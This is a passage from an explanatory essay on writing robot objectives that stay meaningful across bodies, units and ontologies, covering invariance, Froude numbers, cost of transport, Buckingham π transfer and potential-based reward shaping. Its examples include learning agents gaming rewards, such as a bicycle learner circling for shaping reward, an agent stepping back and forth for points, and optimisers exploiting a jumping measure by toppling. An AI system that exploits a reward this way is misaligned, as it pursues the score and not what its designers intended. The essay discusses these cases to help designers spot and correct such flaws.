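In a review posted below Demski's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the problem of ontology is real but found at best a hint of a solution in the essay. In her view, a complete solution would specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and would prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also argued that giving up utility functions is unnecessary, because her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses them and still handles changes of ontology, though it has its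 own restrictions.

Valuing events directly doesn't determine the missing value for the boxes either, because the averaging rule still gives the same single equation. It also doesn't solve the pointers problem, because someone still has to find the event in the agent's model that matches what a person cares about.

It also works only for events that the agent still considers possible. Jeffrey's rule divides by the event's probability, so an event with probability zero has no average. If de Blanc's temperature agent becomes certain that classical atoms don't exist, the event "the atoms in this room have the right average energy" has probability zero.

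## What invariance requires and what it costs

A rule can fail because a robot grew, because a program renumbered its parts or because a new theory of physics has no atoms in it. It would be convenient to write objectives that such changes can't affect. Mathematicians call this property invariance. If U is the objective, x a situation, and g·x the same situation after a change g, then U is invariant to a set of changes if

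U(g·x) = U(x)

for every g in the set and every x. A reward for distance travelled, for example, is invariant to moving the whole course ten metres east.

Translating an objective into a new description is different from having an invariant objective, because translation produces a new function, such as de Blanc's translated utility U′ = U∘φ. If a programmer switches a simulator from metres to feet, the lower limit on the humanoid's torso height has to change from 1.0 to 3.28. The rule "above 1.0" is not invariant to the change of units, but the programmer can easily translate it.

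Anyone who knows φ can carry any objective over to a new body or description. An invariant objective carries over without φ, but it must rank situations equally if the changes turn one into another. In the corridor, "stand at an end" is invariant to swapping left and right, so a robot with that goal can ignore the mirror-image problem. "Stand at the right-hand end" is not invariant, so someone has to find the correct φ.

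### How much an objective can ignore

Suppose a set of changes includes the reverse of each change in it, and the combined effect of any two. Mathematicians call such a set a group. Suppose also that for any two states x and y, some change g in the group turns x into y. If U is invariant to the group, then

U(y) = U(g·x) = U(x)

This holds for every pair of states, so U gives every state the same score, and an agent that maximises U has no reason to choose one action over another.

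A smaller group of changes divides the states into families. Two states belong to the same family if a change in the group turns one into the other. U must be constant within a family but can differ between families, so a designer can choose one value for each family.

A small robot and a large robot can each lie down or stand, which gives four states. The small robot's torso is 0.1 metres up when it lies down and 0.3 metres up when it stands. The large robot's is 0.3 metres up when it lies down and 1.4 metres up when it stands. One change swaps the bodies and keeps the posture. Another swaps the two states with equal torso heights, the small robot standing and the large robot lying down, and leaves the other two alone.

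| Changes to ignore | States that must score the same | Values left to choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 |
| Swapping bodies | Both robots lying; both robots standing | 2 |
| Swapping states of equal height | Small robot standing and large robot lying | 3 |
| Both | All four | 1 |

Either kind of invariance can be sensible. Someone who wants a robot on its feet should ignore which body it has. Someone who wants a camera on the torso to see over a 20 cm wall should ignore everything except height, even if the large robot is lying down. But a designer who asks for both gets a constant score, because the small robot lying down must score the same as the large robot lying down, which must score the same as the small robot standing, which must score the same as the large robot standing.

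The algebra gives no reason to prefer one row of the table to another. To choose a row, the designer has to know whether the goal was to stand or to see over the wall.

### Naming parts by their role

Describing a body part by its role gives an objective one useful kind of invariance. Sims's jumping measure depends on the height of the lowest part, min(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ), which stays the same if a programmer renumbers the parts or represents one block as two blocks glued together.

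An average over body parts doesn't change when the parts are renumbered, but it can change when one part is represented as several. Two parts at heights of 0 and 10 cm have an average height of 5 cm. If the program represents the upper part as two pieces, both at 10 cm, the average rises to 6.7 cm although the creature hasn't changed. Rewards that average over joints or feet have the same weakness, though it matters only if different robots' files divide similar bodies differently.

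A role description still assumes that something fills the role, and usually that only one thing does. "Whatever is doing the driving" works for Google's car, but it picks out two drivers if software steers while a person brakes. The role also has to be relevant to the rule. "Whatever touches the ground" can reasonably replace "feet" in a rule about walking, but a snake couldn't follow a rule to keep whatever touches the ground clean.

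### Speed relative to size

Another approach is to replace quantities in metres or kilograms with ratios that have no units. For walking, the best known is the Froude number,

v² / (gL)

where v is speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and L leg length. *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* recounts that William Froude proposed it to compare ships of very different sizes, and that the zoologist R. McNeill Alexander later used it to estimate the speeds of dinosaurs from their footprints.

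A robot with one-metre legs walking at 1.5 metres per second has a Froude number of 2.25 / 9.81, or about 0.23. A robot with legs a quarter as long has the same Froude number at half the speed, 0.75 metres per second. Both robots would therefore need a comparable walk to earn a reward for reaching a Froude number of 0.23.

A reward for reaching 1.5 metres per second is not invariant to body size, because it requires a Froude number of 0.92 from the small robot. In theory, walking becomes impossible above 1. A walker's body swings over its planted foot in an arc, and above this limit gravity is too weak to hold the body to the arc, so the walker leaves the ground. An average person reaches the limit at about 10 km/h.

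Whether the ratio is the better objective depends on what the robots are for. If they deliver parcels to a door 100 metres away, the large one takes 67 seconds and the small one 133. The Froude number removes that difference, even though it matters to a customer in a hurry.

Using the ratio also assumes that the two bodies move similarly. *Constraints on muscle performance provide a novel explanation for the scaling* notes that animals of very different sizes switch from walking to running at similar Froude numbers, to a first approximation. Preferred speeds fit this pattern less well, since *Locomotor preferences in terrestrial vertebrates* (Lees, Gardiner and colleagues, 2016) measured 112 species of birds and mammals in internet videos and found that larger species chose to walk at lower Froude numbers.

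For running and hopping, the reasoning behind the ratio breaks down. As Labonte, Bishop and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed*, a walker trades height for speed and back again during each step, like a pendulum, whereas a runner's height and speed rise and fall together. They propose a different index, based on how fast muscles can shorten and how much work they can do. (They also define the Froude number as the square root of the ratio above.)

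For medium-sized animals, the two indices give similar predictions. For an insect weighing 10 milligrams, the Froude number predicts a characteristic speed of 0.26 metres per second, and the muscle-based index predicts 0.04. Both figures are extrapolations, so they don't show which index is right. But a designer who scaled a reward from a dog to an insect would have to choose between targets that differ by a factor of six. A robot has motors instead of muscles, so it would probably need its own index.

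Even for walking, someone has to choose which length to use as L. *A new look at the Dynamic Similarity Hypothesis* (Raichlen, Pontzer and Shapiro, 2013) compared chimpanzees, infant baboons, dogs, goats and people. With hip height as L, the chimpanzees and baboons took longer strides for their size than the others at the same Froude number. The difference disappeared when L was the distance from the hip to the leg's centre of mass, which is lower in these primates because of their heavy, grasping feet.

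Raichlen and colleagues also strapped 0.75 kg to each ankle of human volunteers, who then took longer strides although their hips were no higher. With the second definition of L, the change was no longer statistically significant, but it came close (p = 0.07) in a small sample. So a reward based on hip height might treat two robots as equivalent when one has much heavier feet.

### Energy relative to weight

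Cost of transport is a similar ratio for efficiency:

energy / (weight × distance)

A robot that weighs 100 newtons and uses 50 joules per metre has a cost of transport of 0.5, and so does one that weighs ten times as much and uses ten times the energy per metre. The measure doesn't refer to feet or joints, so it also applies to wheels, wings and fins.

Cost of transport does assume that moving the robot's own weight is useful. Suppose that 20 of the 50 joules used per metre run the computer and sensors, and the other 30 move the body. If an engineer adds 100 newtons of ballast, the robot weighs 200 newtons and moving the body takes 60 joules per metre, for a total of 80. The cost of transport falls from 0.5 to 80/200, or 0.4, so the robot appears more efficient while using 60% more energy. The measure can therefore favour a heavier body, much as fitness divided by volume favoured a smaller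 one.

Dividing by cargo weight removes the benefit of ballast, but the result is undefined for an inspection robot because it carries no cargo.

### The same objective for a larger pendulum

Engineers have used ratios of this kind to move a trained controller from one machine to another. They rely on the Buckingham π theorem. Under this theorem, a relation between n physical quantities, measured in d basic units, can usually be rewritten as a relation between n − d numbers without units. In *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, Girard (2023) interprets the approach as making a controller invariant to the scaling of units. He proves that the best controller for one machine, suitably rescaled, is also the best for another if all of these unitless numbers match.

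Those numbers include the settings of the objective. Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, tested the method on a pendulum that a motor swings upright. The objective is to minimise the total of

w₁ × angle² + w₂ × torque²

over the run, where w₁ and w₂ are weights. Seven quantities define the problem, measured in units of mass, length and time, so four pure numbers have to match. The table shows their simulated pendulum and what a pendulum twice as heavy and twice as long would need under the same gravity.

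| Quantity | Original | Larger pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| Length | 2 m | 4 m |
| Maximum torque | 8 N m | 32 N m |
| Length of run | 10 s | 14.1 s |
| w₁, weight on angle | 1 | 0.71 |
| w₂, weight on torque | 0.01 | 0.00044 |

With these values, the old controller works perfectly on the larger pendulum if a program multiplies the measured swing speed by 1.41 before passing it to the controller and multiplies the controller's torque by 4.

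If the designer keeps the same weights, the same formula now defines a different problem. The larger pendulum needs four times the torque, so torque counts 16 times as much relative to angle, and the best policy may be to let the pendulum hang. This is why the Go1 needed a smaller weight on effort than the simpler four-legged figure, and why Bohlinger and colleagues gave the heavy Talos a smaller weight on torque than the little OP3.

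Pascoa and colleagues found that rescaled controllers lost no performance on systems whose dimensionless numbers matched, and generally outperformed unscaled ones when the numbers differed. This held for simulated pendulums, a real pendulum with movable weights, and the Half-Cheetah. But they scaled the Half-Cheetah's controller by total mass, the length of the back thigh and gravity. If only the torso gets longer, none of these changes, so the method makes no adjustment.

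They also warn that total rewards are comparable only between systems whose numbers match. A score of −20 on one pendulum can't be ranked against −25 on another with a relatively weaker motor. The outer search in co-design compares such scores, because most of the bodies it tries are not scaled copies of each other.

### Extra reward that cancels out

Designers often add rewards for progress, which can change what an agent learns to do. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

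Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a short path in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point for every step, and the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can gain points forever by going back and forth. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the agent loses 2 points on the round trip, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

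Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that the slides discuss, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for every state, such as the height of the torso or closeness to a goal, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Whatever the potential, the best policy stays the same. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, no other kind of change is safe unless one knows more about the problem. Fu and colleagues used terms of the same form to separate shaping from the true reward.

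The reason is that the potentials cancel. With discounting, the additions over n steps are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts. If γ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. In an endless run, shaping therefore changes the total reward by exactly −Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the best one remains the best.

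In co-design, however, the starting state depends on the body. Suppose Φ is torso height in metres, and two bodies have the following totals with their best controllers:

| Body | Total without shaping | Starting potential | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| B | 9.8 | 0.1 | 9.7 |

Shaping leaves the best controller for each body unchanged but reverses the ranking of the two bodies, so the outer search selects B. This happens whenever A's lead without shaping (here 0.2) is smaller than the difference in starting potential (here 0.4). The height-based bonus penalises A, the taller robot, for starting tall, which is the opposite of what a designer might expect.

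The totals differ slightly when runs stop early. Suppose γ is 0.99, the run lasts 100 steps, and both robots keep their torsos at the starting height. Then γⁿ is about 0.37, and B still wins, with a total of 9.74 to A's 9.68. With no discounting, the potentials at the start and end cancel, and A wins again. But if a robot ended the run higher than it started, its total would include the difference in potential as a bonus.

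A designer who knows about the shift can easily correct it by adding Φ(s₀) back to each total, or by giving each body its own potential, such as the height of the torso above its starting height, so that every body starts with a potential of zero. The simplest remedy is to train with the shaped reward and use the original reward to choose between bodies, much as Fang and colleagues separate the training reward R from the fitness F.

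### When two rewards count as the same

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later worked out which changes to a reward leave a given result unchanged, such as the set of best policies or the ranking of behaviours (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). They group together rewards that give the same result. A source of data is good enough for a purpose if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result for that purpose.

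If the purpose is only to find the best policies in one fixed environment, a great many rewards will do. Skalse and colleagues prove that R₂ has the same best policies as R₁ exactly when there is some function Ψ of the state for which

average of (R₂ + γΨ(s′)) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality only for the actions that are best under R₁. Ψ(s) is the value of state s under the new reward. So one can give each state any value at all, set the rewards so that the best actions achieve it, and let all the other actions fall short by one point or by a million. Potential-based shaping is a special case. (Ng and colleagues called it the only safe kind because they wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on knowing the environment or its best actions.)

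A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. If the probability of choosing an action falls in a known, regular way as the action gets worse, an observer can learn how much worse each action is. The million-point penalty then no longer fits the data. According to both Skalse and colleagues and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the only remaining ambiguities are potential-based shaping and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

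That second ambiguity is harmless until the body changes. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to step forward, and half the time it slips and stays put. These two rewards have the same average:

| | Steps forward | Slips | Average on smooth feet | With feet that never slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward P | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reward Q | −96 | 100 | 2 | −96 |

No demonstration with the smooth feet can distinguish P from Q. With better feet, a robot trained on P walks, while one trained on Q does all it can to avoid stepping forward. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that if an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any average value we choose, some reward fits all the old evidence and gives the action that value.

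The theorem shows that such rewards exist, but it doesn't show that a learning algorithm would select them. An algorithm biased toward simple rewards might well select P. The theorem also applies only to rewards that can depend on the result of a step. Rewards that depend only on the current state avoid this ambiguity, but they can be ambiguous in other ways, as the example of the Knight's black and white squares showed.

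In co-design, the reward must rank the bodies correctly as well as give each one its best behaviour, because the outer search compares bodies. Multiplying B's rewards by 1.1 wouldn't change B's best policy, but it would raise B's total from 9.8 to 10.78 and put it ahead of A. A designer who tunes the reward separately for each robot can change the ranking this way by accident.

### Checking an objective on other bodies

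Most of these problems can come to light before any training, because a program can score a situation without knowing how to bring it about. A designer can run the following check:

1. List some outcomes in plain words, such as "standing", "lying down" and "walked to the door", including some that the objective is supposed to reject.
2. Set up each outcome in the simulator for several bodies, and record the score.
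3. Repeat with the same outcomes described differently, for instance with the parts renumbered, the units changed or one block split into two.
4. Have someone rank the outcomes without seeing the scores, and look for disagreements.

Suppose we want a robot to be standing. The table compares two measures of this: torso height, and torso height as a share of each robot's normal standing height. It includes the two robots from the four-state example and adds a flat, crab-like one.

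| Outcome | Torso height (m) | Share of normal height |
|---|---|---|
| Small robot standing | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Small robot lying down | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Large robot standing | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Large robot lying down | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Flat robot on its feet | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Flat robot on its back | 0.1 | 1.00 |

For either of the first two robots alone, both measures score standing higher than lying down. The first measure fails when the two robots are compared, because the large one scores as much lying down as the small one does standing. The second measure passes that test but fails on the flat robot. The result of the check therefore depends on which bodies it includes, and it is worth including some that differ in kind as well as in size.

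For a reward that accumulates over time, the designer should score whole recordings, because the shift that shaping causes appears only in the total. For objectives about what an agent could do, such as empowerment, the designer also needs a list of the actions available to each body.

A change in ranking can be appropriate. Two of the ants that Fang and colleagues used for comparison covered 390 and 143 units of distance. The first came from Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, and the second from a language model that designed only bodies. Dividing by volume changes their scores to 707 and 5,204 and reverses their order, because the first ant has about 20 times the volume of the second. The reversal is useful if the aim is to save material, but not if the robot has to cross a field 300 units wide.

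The check covers only outcomes that somebody thought of, and a list drawn up before Krčah's jumping experiment would probably have left out toppling. Optimisers are good at finding such cases, so after each search the designer can watch what the highest scorers do, add their behaviour to the list and score it on the other bodies.
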